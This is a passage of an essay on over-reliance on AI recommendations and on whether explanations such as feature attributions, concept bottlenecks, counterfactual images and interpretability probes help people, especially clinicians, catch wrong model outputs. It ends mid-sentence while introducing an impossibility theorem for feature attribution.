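People may accept wrong answers because checking is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five studies with 731 online participants. They had to pick which of four possible exits could be reached in a maze of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests.

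In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, while the others also saw a highlighted route to it. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in the small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, or in the medium ones, where Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help. In the large mazes it reduced over-reliance by an estimated 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76), measured on the statistical model's scale rather than in percentage points.

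The second study added 170 people who received the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information as the highlighted line, but participants had to trace them through the maze themselves. In both medium and large mazes, they over-relied more than people who saw the line, and about as much as people who received no explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then made errors in the large mazes as obvious as they could by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. In another study, with 114 participants, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. A final study measured how much of a 100-credit reward 76 people would give up to have an explanation. They gave up about 19 credits more for the highlighted line than for written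 directions.

These results are good evidence that over-reliance depends partly on how much effort checking takes. They are weaker evidence about how often real explanations reduce that effort. Whenever the simulated AI made a mistake, it drew a line through a wall, and few real models expose their errors so clearly. Before the maze studies, the team ran two similar studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped early after seeing no large effect. They now suspect that even the longer passages were too easy to skim. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few explanation techniques that make checking much less work than doing the task by hand.

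### When overriding makes things worse

A recipient who catches many errors can still lower overall accuracy by rejecting too many correct recommendations. Suppose the task has a yes/no answer, so that overriding the model always flips the answer. Let w be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, h the share of those wrong outputs that the recipient overrides, and f the share of right outputs that the recipient overrides. Out of N cases, the recipient fixes h × w × N errors and makes f × (1 − w) × N new ones. Review therefore raises accuracy only if hw is greater than f(1 − w), which means that

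h/f > (1 − w)/w.

If a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the recipient overrides 60% of the wrong outputs and 15% of the right ones, she corrects 60 errors but introduces 135. Accuracy falls from 90% to 82.5%. She is four times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, but because right outputs are nine times as common, she would have to be more than nine times as likely for her overrides to improve accuracy.

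The required ratio rises steeply as models improve. Here is the same recipient, still with h = 60% and f = 15%, reviewing 1,000 outputs from three models:

| Accuracy of the model alone | h/f must exceed | Errors fixed | Errors made | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 120 | 120 | 80% |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | 135 | 82.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 6 | about 149 | about 84.8% |

To improve on the 99% model, she would have to wrongly override fewer than six of its 990 right answers. People would probably override a better model less often, but they would have to become extremely selective.

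Accuracy weights all errors equally, although some are often worse than others. If all 1,000 outputs of the 90% model recommend discharge, review keeps 60 patients in hospital who would have deteriorated at home, and another 135 who didn't need to stay. The review is worthwhile if wrongly discharging a patient is more than 2.25 times as bad as keeping one in hospital unnecessarily. Review helps less when there are more than two possible answers, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

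How often people follow a model reveals little about how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two-thirds of the time and that people follow two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only its wrong outputs, but 33.3% if they override only its right ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring responses to right and wrong outputs separately. In one of its studies, showing people the AI's prediction improved their accuracy, while adding an explanation increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

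Easy verification helps people accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones, so even a model that is usually wrong can be useful. Fok and Weld give the example of an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time but explains its answers so well that people can always tell when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone accepts the right answers and classifies the other images herself, which raises her accuracy to 82%.

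### What the recipient did not already know

An explanation can improve a decision only by changing it, which requires information that the recipient can use and wasn't already using. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) makes this precise with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each outcome is given any combination of facts, and who always chooses the action with the best expected result. In the paper's example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless one scores 0, and not ordering one scores 0.5. The ideal doctor orders a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above one half.

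Now give this doctor a feature attribution. Software computes it from the patient's data and the model's prediction, so if she already has both, the attribution can't change the probability of disease. Her best action and expected score stay the same. In symbols, with R for the best achievable expected score, X for the facts, Ŷ for the prediction and Z for the explanation:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

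If X includes everything the model used, the prediction is also worthless to her. The result does not apply to an explanation that adds new information, such as a web page she hasn't seen.

Real doctors don't know all these probabilities, and they overlook things on the chart. They can learn a new pattern from a prediction, and an explanation can draw their attention to a fact they hadn't used. The maze experiments show how much presentation matters. An ideal solver would need neither the highlighted line nor the written directions, but only the line helped real people.

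Guo and colleagues propose first recording the decisions people make without an explanation, then estimating how much the explanation would help an ideal decision-maker who already had those decisions. They applied this to an earlier study in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information beyond people's own judgments, and the measured changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. In a study of fake hotel reviews, where people did poorly on their own, highlighting influential words raised accuracy by 10 points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the gain may not have come from the explanation's content.

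The same reasoning applies to choosing a model. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that a model's value to a person depends on what its output adds to the person's own information, which a benchmark score for the model alone does not measure. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that people improved more when the model gave them more of the information they were not already using.

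Guo and colleagues also reject the claim that an explanation must enable verification to be useful. A warning that a model is unreliable, worded identically for every patient, doesn't help a doctor verify the recommendation for any of them, but it may still help by making her rely more on what she knows. This seems a fair objection to the word "only" in Fok and Weld's thesis. The bar chart on the ward didn't enable verification either, but it helped by leading the doctor to count the woman's breaths.

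### Checking an answer without following the reasons

A person can verify an answer without understanding how anyone reached it. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, developed with the AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line per second, without stopping, would take more than six months.

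The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The communities had confirmed that the statement was the right one, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that the proof was valid. Checking the statement relied most on human judgment, and experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge therefore could not have worded the statement to suit his proof.

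Computers did most of the remaining checking. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logged the successful compilation of all 175,187 modules, and one independently written checker accepted the full proof in less than half an hour. Two of the checkers have been proved unable to accept a false proof. These checks did not require trusting Alpöge or Claude. But KIberblick reported that nobody had yet understood the proof, and Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on 25 November that it still lacked a complete human explanation.

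Mathematicians could thus be sure of the answer before reviewing the reasons for it. But a doctor who reviews the basis of a recommendation, as the Cures Act expects, can easily be left not knowing whether the recommendation is right.

Medicine has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for most of its questions. A program could confirm that the ward software added up a CURB-65 pneumonia score correctly, but it could not derive from the chart that a particular patient will be safe at home, because no set of rules connects the chart to that outcome with certainty.

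### Three conditions for catching an error

For an explanation to help a recipient catch an error in a particular case, three conditions have to hold:

1. The recipient can perceive the relevant evidence, either in the explanation or by following it to the patient, the document or some other source.
2. The recipient knows how that evidence bears on the outcome, and knows it independently of the model.
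3. The recipient can afford the time and effort of checking.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as a search for signs of trouble, which people can miss because of a poor interface, too little time or a lack of training. Fok and Weld draw on older research into group decisions, which examines when a member with the right answer can convince the others. The group needs shared concepts and enough information, and the other members must know enough to recognise a correct solution. The person with the answer also needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

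The woman's breathing rate meets all three conditions. The doctor can count her breaths, he knew before he saw the software that fast breathing is a bad sign in pneumonia, and the count takes a minute. A learned feature that combines a dozen blood values fails the second condition, even if the screen displays every value.

The third condition depends on how much time the clinician has, given the other patients he must see. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians did not have time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

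## What if the model relies on features that experts do not recognise?

The ward doctor already knew what fast breathing means in pneumonia, but he may have no such knowledge of the features a network relies on. The network may use a familiar feature in a surprising way, such as by counting a chronic illness in the patient's favour. It may use something people can see or measure but don't know how to interpret. Or it may use a pattern people can't perceive, sometimes because it consists of many weak cues.

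### Asthma as a sign of low risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

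A less accurate system in the same project produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which reduced their risk of dying to below average. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk.

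The researchers were sure that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They could have fixed this, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they didn't know what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, in which case the networks might have recommended sending them home too. They therefore chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

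Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible model on 14,199 of the project's patients, using 46 features. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The model used 10 pairs, so a person can inspect the whole model as 56 graphs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression on the same patients. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model lost little accuracy, if any.

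The new model also learned the asthma rule. It gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. It also gave lower risks to patients with no urea result, much as the ward's network did with missing lactate. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk.

Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on who is using the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers a model with such rules good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to predict outcomes for patients who get the usual care, whereas a doctor deciding on discharge needs to know what would happen without that care. Testing the model on more old records wouldn't show this, because those patients also got the usual care.

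A recipient has a fair chance of catching this kind of error in a single case. A doctor who sees that asthma lowered a patient's estimated risk can disregard that part of the estimate, because she knows what asthma is and how hospitals treat people who have it. She can do this only if the explanation shows her the asthma term. Her surprise is only a reason to look for a cause, since a pattern in the records that contradicts the textbook is sometimes correct.

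### Sex in a photograph of the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97 and estimated age to within about three and a half years on average. Nobody had thought that these photographs contained such information, at least not in measurable form.

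The team produced maps highlighting the parts of the photographs that influenced each model's predictions. Ophthalmologists who did not know what each model was predicting then described the maps for 100 images. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, the pale area where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The maps for age and smoking highlighted blood vessels, while those for body mass index highlighted no particular feature.

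Any eye doctor can find the optic disc, but the map doesn't show whether to look at its size, its colour, its edge or the vessels that cross it. The maps also may not match what the best networks did, because they came from smaller, less accurate networks that the team trained separately. *Mask of Truth* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in glaucoma detection, where a model could focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature of it. The review *Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes* (2026) points out that several studies never formally checked whether the highlighted regions corresponded to meaningful damage in the small vessels.

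A doctor doesn't need software to tell her a patient's sex, so not knowing how the network predicts it does no harm. It matters more for predictions she can't look up. Poplin and colleagues also predicted heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events within five years, with an AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard European risk calculator. The validation group had only 150 such events, so both figures are rough. A doctor who disagreed with the calculator could check the patient's blood pressure and cholesterol, but if she disagreed with the network, studying the highlighted part of the retina would tell her little about the patient's heart.

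### Race in an X-ray

Sometimes the reviewer has no particular region of the image to study. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which human experts can't do. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.97 and 0.99. It was at least 0.96 when the team tested each network on the other two collections.

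The team then tried to find the feature responsible, by predicting race from other information about the patients and by removing parts of the images:

| What the model had to work with | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index, no image | 0.55 |
| List of diagnoses, no image | 0.61 at most |
| X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-ray with any one-ninth blanked out | 0.90–0.91 |
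| Top left ninth of the X-ray only | 0.87 |
| Bottom middle ninth only | 0.60 |
| X-ray with random noise added | 0.74–0.80 |

The tests did not all compare the same racial groups, so small differences between rows mean little. But no single region or tissue seems essential. In another test, the team filtered out the larger shapes and left only fine texture. The networks still performed well on images so degraded that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. The AUC also stayed above 0.86 when the team covered the regions that a heatmap marked as important. Banerjee and colleagues never identified the feature, and it may be a combination of many features.

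Banerjee and colleagues also took a network trained to detect disease, kept its learned features fixed, and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86, so the features contained information about race even though the network had not been trained to predict it. They consider it likely that the network's diagnoses depended on race, but this result does not establish that.

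They warn that if a model used race to misdiagnose every Black patient, radiologists could not tell from the images. That is a little too strong, because a radiologist who reads an X-ray herself may well notice a wrong diagnosis. But she would not discover why it was wrong, so she would have no reason to be more careful with the next Black patient. A hospital could find the pattern by comparing error rates across racial groups, but it would need many patients and a record of their race.

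### A discovery or an accident of the data

An unfamiliar feature may reflect a real fact about the body or an accident of data collection. Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans, neither of which leaves any known trace in the knee. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

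Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* explains that networks that predict beer drinking from knee X-rays often rely on differences between X-ray machines or clinical sites. For example, people at one site may drink more beer than people at another, and the sites' X-rays may look slightly different. When the researchers tried to remove such differences, the networks used other patterns. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

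Patterns like these are called shortcuts. They predict the answer in the training data, but may not do so reliably elsewhere. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists several documented cases, including a hip fracture dataset in which the identity of the scanner predicted the labels perfectly. In another case, models used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Chest drains are a treatment for the condition, so a model that relies on them will do best on patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. *RoentMod* (2026) adds the markers that staff place on X-rays to show left and right, which can reveal whether an image came from intensive care or an outpatient clinic.

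The recipient can't tell from one case whether an unfamiliar feature is a discovery or a shortcut. Suppose that a model is right about 80% of patients at a particular hospital, and that the feature it uses reflects either anatomy or the type of scanner. Both explanations predict the same accuracy at that hospital, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1 if the model gets the next patient right and 0.2/0.2 = 1 if it gets the patient wrong. Neither result favours one explanation over the other, and a thousand more patients under the same conditions would not help. To separate the explanations, someone has to test the model under different conditions, for instance on images from a different scanner.

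Testing at other hospitals is useful but may not show whether a feature is reliable. The retinal networks did well on two groups of patients, but each group came from the same source as some of the training images. The race networks passed a harder test, on collections they had not been trained on. A rule about asthma or chest drains could pass that test too, since many hospitals give similar treatment. Someone also has to find out why the feature predicts the outcome. Health Imaging reports that the Dartmouth team thinks discoveries made with such networks need far more proof than a correlation. The team also cautions that even if a network can learn a shortcut, a network trained for another purpose may not use it.

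### Restricting the model to named concepts

Developers can try to avoid unfamiliar features by using a concept bottleneck model, which bases every prediction on a list of concepts that people have named. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification of vascular and neurodegenerative diseases* (2026), a review, classifies models that first predict clinical concepts as interpretable by design.

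The developers choose the concepts, such as fluid around the lung, and experts mark which training images show each one. A network learns to score new images for every concept. A second model, often much simpler, then learns to predict the outcome from those scores alone.

Suppose that such a model reads the chest X-ray of the woman on the ward. It gives a score of 0.9 for fluid around the lung and 0.2 for infection in more than one lobe. With invented weights, the second stage might compute

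log-odds of deterioration = −3 + 2 × fluid + 1.5 × lobes,

which comes to −0.9, or a probability of 29%. The doctor shows the image to a radiologist, who sees no fluid. He changes that score to 0, the log-odds fall to −2.7, and the probability falls to 6%.

This is about as useful as an explanation of a single case can be, provided that the recipient can recognise the concepts and has time to check them. She can't learn from it whether fluid should have a weight of 2, because that depends on evidence from many patients. A mistake like the asthma rule could still be present in the second stage, although someone could see it there.

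A more awkward problem is leakage, in which the concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. The second stage receives a number such as 0.9 rather than a plain yes. If the developers train both stages together, training will shift the scores to improve the final prediction. When fluid is present, its score might settle near 0.97 for images from portable X-ray machines and 0.91 for other images. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so the difference would help to predict deterioration. The doctor would see "fluid present", agree, and have no reason to consider which machine was used. Race could leak in the same way, because much of a chest X-ray carries information about it.

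A concept bottleneck can't make an unfamiliar feature reviewable, because it only works with concepts that people can already name. Nobody has a name for whatever distinguishes men's optic discs from women's, so the model would have to do without that feature or let it leak into the score for another concept. Developers can reduce this leakage by passing on only a yes or no for each concept, though this may make the model less accurate.

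### Describing what changes the model's answer

Researchers can also let a model learn its own features and ask experts to describe them afterwards. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) did this for five programs, including two smartphone apps, meant to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it.

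For each program, the team trained image generators to make two altered versions of a photograph, called counterfactual images. The program would classify one as benign and the other as malignant. The team designed the training so that the images would look realistic, stay close to the original, and differ from it only in ways that pushed the program's output in the intended direction. Two dermatologists then compared the versions independently, under blinded conditions, and recorded every difference they could describe. Between them, they annotated thousands of images.

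The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But the programs also responded to the surrounding skin, including its hair, texture and pinkness. The team tested the effect of pinkness by changing the colour of 20,260 images. Making them pinker shifted one program's output towards benign and another's towards malignant. The team attributes this to lighting or camera settings, which have no bearing on whether a mole is cancerous.

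Darker surrounding skin made the programs more likely to output "malignant". The generators could not separate skin tone from lighting, so the audit did not determine which was responsible. The dermatologists could also report only what they noticed and could describe, so an audit like this might miss a pattern like the one that reveals race in X-rays.

The program that best matched the dermatologists on which version looked more malignant was not the most accurate. Experts therefore cannot reliably judge a program's accuracy by whether it seems to use the right features.

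DeGrave and colleagues also used the method on individual mistakes. One app classified a benign lesion as melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. A dermatologist who saw this during the consultation could have given the app's answer less weight. In another false alarm, the same app responded to dark colour and an irregular network of pigment. The dermatologists on the team found that lesion worrying for the same reason and would have taken a biopsy, so the explanation would only have strengthened their confidence in a wrong answer. The team already knew the correct diagnoses, and the audit did not test whether doctors who see such images while deciding would catch more errors.

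Another difficulty with using counterfactual images for single patients is that the recipient has to trust the image generator as well as the classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that a change in the image may reflect how the generator has learned to depict diseased tissue rather than what the classifier responds to. It proposes a method that avoids generative models. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (Min, You and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing methods can change a patient's apparent demographic attributes when they should change only the signs of disease. A doctor might then blame the classifier for a change that the generator introduced. More realistic images don't solve this, and might make the mistake harder to notice.

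Counterfactuals are better supported as a research tool. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) studied a network that predicts a genetic property of bowel tumours from microscope images. They worried that it might be responding to the dyes used to stain the tissue. From each original image and its counterfactual, they made two hybrids, one with the original tissue structure and the new staining, and the other with the new structure and the original staining. They ran the network on all four images to estimate how much of the change in its output came from structure and how much from staining. Most of it came from structure, which makes it less likely that the network was using staining as a shortcut. They still treat the counterfactuals only as explanations of the network,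 and look for separate evidence about the biology.

### Teaching people what the model learned

An expert who learns a model's unfamiliar concept can judge for herself where it applies. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried teaching experts such concepts from AlphaZero, a system that mastered chess solely by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from the network that seemed to go beyond existing chess knowledge and chose positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts and got better at solving such positions.

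Four players are a small sample, but they were among the people least likely to have anything left to learn from a chess position. Their improvement suggests that experts can learn to recognise features that were unfamiliar to them. A grandmaster who has learned the concept can use it in a new position without an explanation, so she has some knowledge of her own for checking the machine's advice.

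It would be harder to do the same in medicine. Chess has fixed rules, and players can test an idea by replaying the same position as often as they like, but a doctor can't go back and try a different decision on the same patient. If researchers had taught the asthma rule to doctors before anyone worked out its cause, the doctors would have become better at predicting deaths in the old records but worse at deciding whom to admit, so someone has to establish that a medical concept is sound before teaching it.

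### From a network's internals to a blood test

A recent attempt to extract a medical feature completed part of this process. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on data about DNA and methylation, a chemical modification that affects how genes work. Researchers used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that circulate in blood. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, investigated what the system was using.

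Goodfire first trained small models, called probes, to read known properties of a DNA fragment from the network's internal numbers. The probes recovered both its length and its methylation. This showed that the network held the information, but did not show that the diagnosis depended on it. Goodfire then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates those numbers into features, and traced which features drove the classification. Nine of them accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Goodfire had not expected this, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.

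Goodfire did the next step without the large model. It computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. It then resampled the training data 100 times and kept the 11 features selected in at least 90 of the samples. A logistic regression on those 11 features reached an AUC of 0.78 in a separate group of 25 people, compared with 0.55 for a similar model based on methylation. Adding the other kinds of features to fragment length raised the AUC to 0.84.

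The main weakness is the small number of people, with 81 in the training group and 25 in the test group. Because the test group is so small, the 95% interval for the 0.78 is wide, from 0.56 to 0.95, and overlaps considerably with the interval for methylation, from 0.29 to 0.79. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length may track the disease or may only correlate with some aspect of data collection. The test group differed from the training group in age and method of diagnosis, and possibly in sample collection and sequencing. It is encouraging that the signal persisted despite these differences, but larger studies are still needed.

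For now, the finding is more useful to researchers than to doctors. A doctor who learned that a positive result was due to unusually short DNA fragments would not know what length to expect in a healthy person of the patient's age, or what else shortens the fragments. Larger studies could supply those facts, and laboratories could then report fragment length with a normal range, as they do for urea. This would let a doctor question a result without knowing anything about Pleiades.

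Goodfire has also explained individual predictions on a much larger scale. *Life Sciences* describes its open database of interpretable predictions for 4.2 million genetic variants, covering everything in ClinVar, a public archive of variants and their effects on health. A geneticist could look up her patient's variant and compare the stated reasons with what she knows about the gene. This is much closer to reviewing an individual case than a general finding about DNA fragments is, although she could check only the reasons that refer to biology she already understands. Goodfire reports leading accuracy on 839,000 of the variants, but accuracy does not measure how often a geneticist would notice a wrong prediction.

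## Do feature attributions expose wrong recommendations?

Feature attributions avoid some of the trouble with unfamiliar features because they usually score the original inputs, such as urea and breathing rate, rather than the features the network builds from them. A bar chart of scores would also show the key variables, which the FDA found missing from its mammogram example. How the software calculates the scores partly determines whether the chart would help the doctor on the ward notice a wrong recommendation.

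### Dividing the output among the inputs

Some of the most common attribution methods use Shapley values, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its members that comes from game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the inputs as the team and the model's output as the winnings.

Suppose a model scores a patient's risk from 0 to 100 using two features, high urea (A) and fast breathing (B). It gives 10 with neither feature, 20 with A alone, 30 with B alone and 60 with both. A patient who has both is 50 points above the starting value, and the method has to divide those points between A and B. The amount that each adds depends on which comes first, so the method tries both orders and takes the average:

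| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 − 10 = 10 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| B first, then A | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

A therefore gets 20 and B gets 30, which together with the starting value of 10 make 60. For any number of inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The second bracket is the amount that i adds to the group, and the first is the share of all orderings in which exactly that group comes before i. With two inputs, each share is 1/2.

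The number of groups doubles with each added input and exceeds a million at 20 inputs, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. It also needs a way to represent a missing input, since most models require a value for every input. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, averages the model's output over values that the missing inputs might have had. A common simplification treats the inputs as independent, which can result in running the model on impossible patients, such as a 20-year-old who has smoked for 30 years.

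Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties. The scores and the starting value add up to the output. An absent input gets a score of zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, that input's score doesn't fall. These are sensible rules for dividing an output among its inputs, but the scores can satisfy all three even when the output is wrong.

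### Three other methods

Ribeiro and colleagues' method is called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It makes many altered copies of a case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph, and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum, g, to the outputs of the model, f, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. It chooses the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches f near the case, π defines what counts as near, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. The weights in g are the scores. In the example above, ignoring the penalty, LIME would give A a score between 20 and 30 and B between 30 and 40, depending on how sharply it discounts more distant copies.

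*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which suits neural networks because it uses the slope of the output with respect to each input. The method starts from a baseline, such as an all-black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and adds up the slopes along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt,

where x is the actual input, b is the baseline, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. These scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. The choice of baseline matters a great deal. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the actual image gets a score of zero, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero, however much the network relies on that pixel being black. This would be awkward for a collapsed lung, where the escaped air looks dark on an X-ray.

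*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a method for convolutional networks, which process images by scanning them for patterns. The last scanning layer produces a set of small grids, each recording where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the output would respond to a change in each grid, then adds the grids together, weighted by those measurements. It enlarges the sum and overlays it on the image as a heatmap. The heatmap is coarse because the grids have far fewer cells than the image has pixels.

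### What the scores leave out

A doctor who sees scores of 20 for urea and 30 for breathing learns which inputs raised the predicted risk, and she can check that both inputs are correct. She doesn't learn whether high urea should add 20 points. That depends on facts about patients, not the model, so she would have to know it already, as with the asthma rule.

The scores may also mislead her about what would happen if an input were wrong. Suppose the urea result belongs to another patient and the correct result is normal. She might subtract urea's 20 points from 60 and get 40, but the model gives 30 to a patient with fast breathing alone. Together, the two features add 20 points more than they do separately. The Shapley method splits those extra points evenly between the features, so the chart doesn't show them separately.

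The chart also has no bar for anything that isn't among the model's inputs, such as the confusion of the woman on the ward.

On an image, as with the maps of the retina, the scores show which parts influenced the model's output but not what it was about those parts that mattered. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a network's top guess for a photograph containing an acoustic guitar was "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They count this in the explanation's favour because it shows that the network behaves reasonably even when its top guess is wrong. That is fair if the aim is to judge the network. But for someone deciding whether this guitar is electric, the highlighting is a believable reason for the wrong answer, since both kinds of guitar have a fretboard.

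### Methods that disagree about the same case

The example with urea and breathing shows that two methods can disagree without either being wrong. SHAP gives A 20 points, while a version of LIME that counts only the closest copies gives it 30. They differ because SHAP averages over situations in which breathing is normal, while this version of LIME measures what happens near this patient, whose breathing is fast.

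Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often attribution methods disagree. They applied six methods to models trained on records of criminal defendants, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For the news articles, they compared each method's 11 highest-scoring words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words appeared in the same position in both lists. Methods tended to disagree more when there were more inputs, and possibly when the model was more complex.

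For the photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether the features were patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Some agreement is expected, because that version of SHAP is essentially LIME with different weights. For single pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

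Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often run into disagreements. One described a rejected loan for which a bankruptcy counted towards the rejection in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate online study, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

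A loan officer would probably see only the chart the software maker had chosen, so she would have no reason to suspect that another chart would differ. If she saw the chart that showed the bankruptcy making rejection less likely, she might question the recommendation, but the other chart would reassure her.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

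### Simple questions that attributions can fail to answer

Even a single, correctly calculated attribution may not tell the recipient how the model behaves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers questions such as whether a higher income would raise a loan applicant's chances, or whether a hospital's watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline. In a linear method, if the model is a sum of functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

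The theorem also has two conditions:

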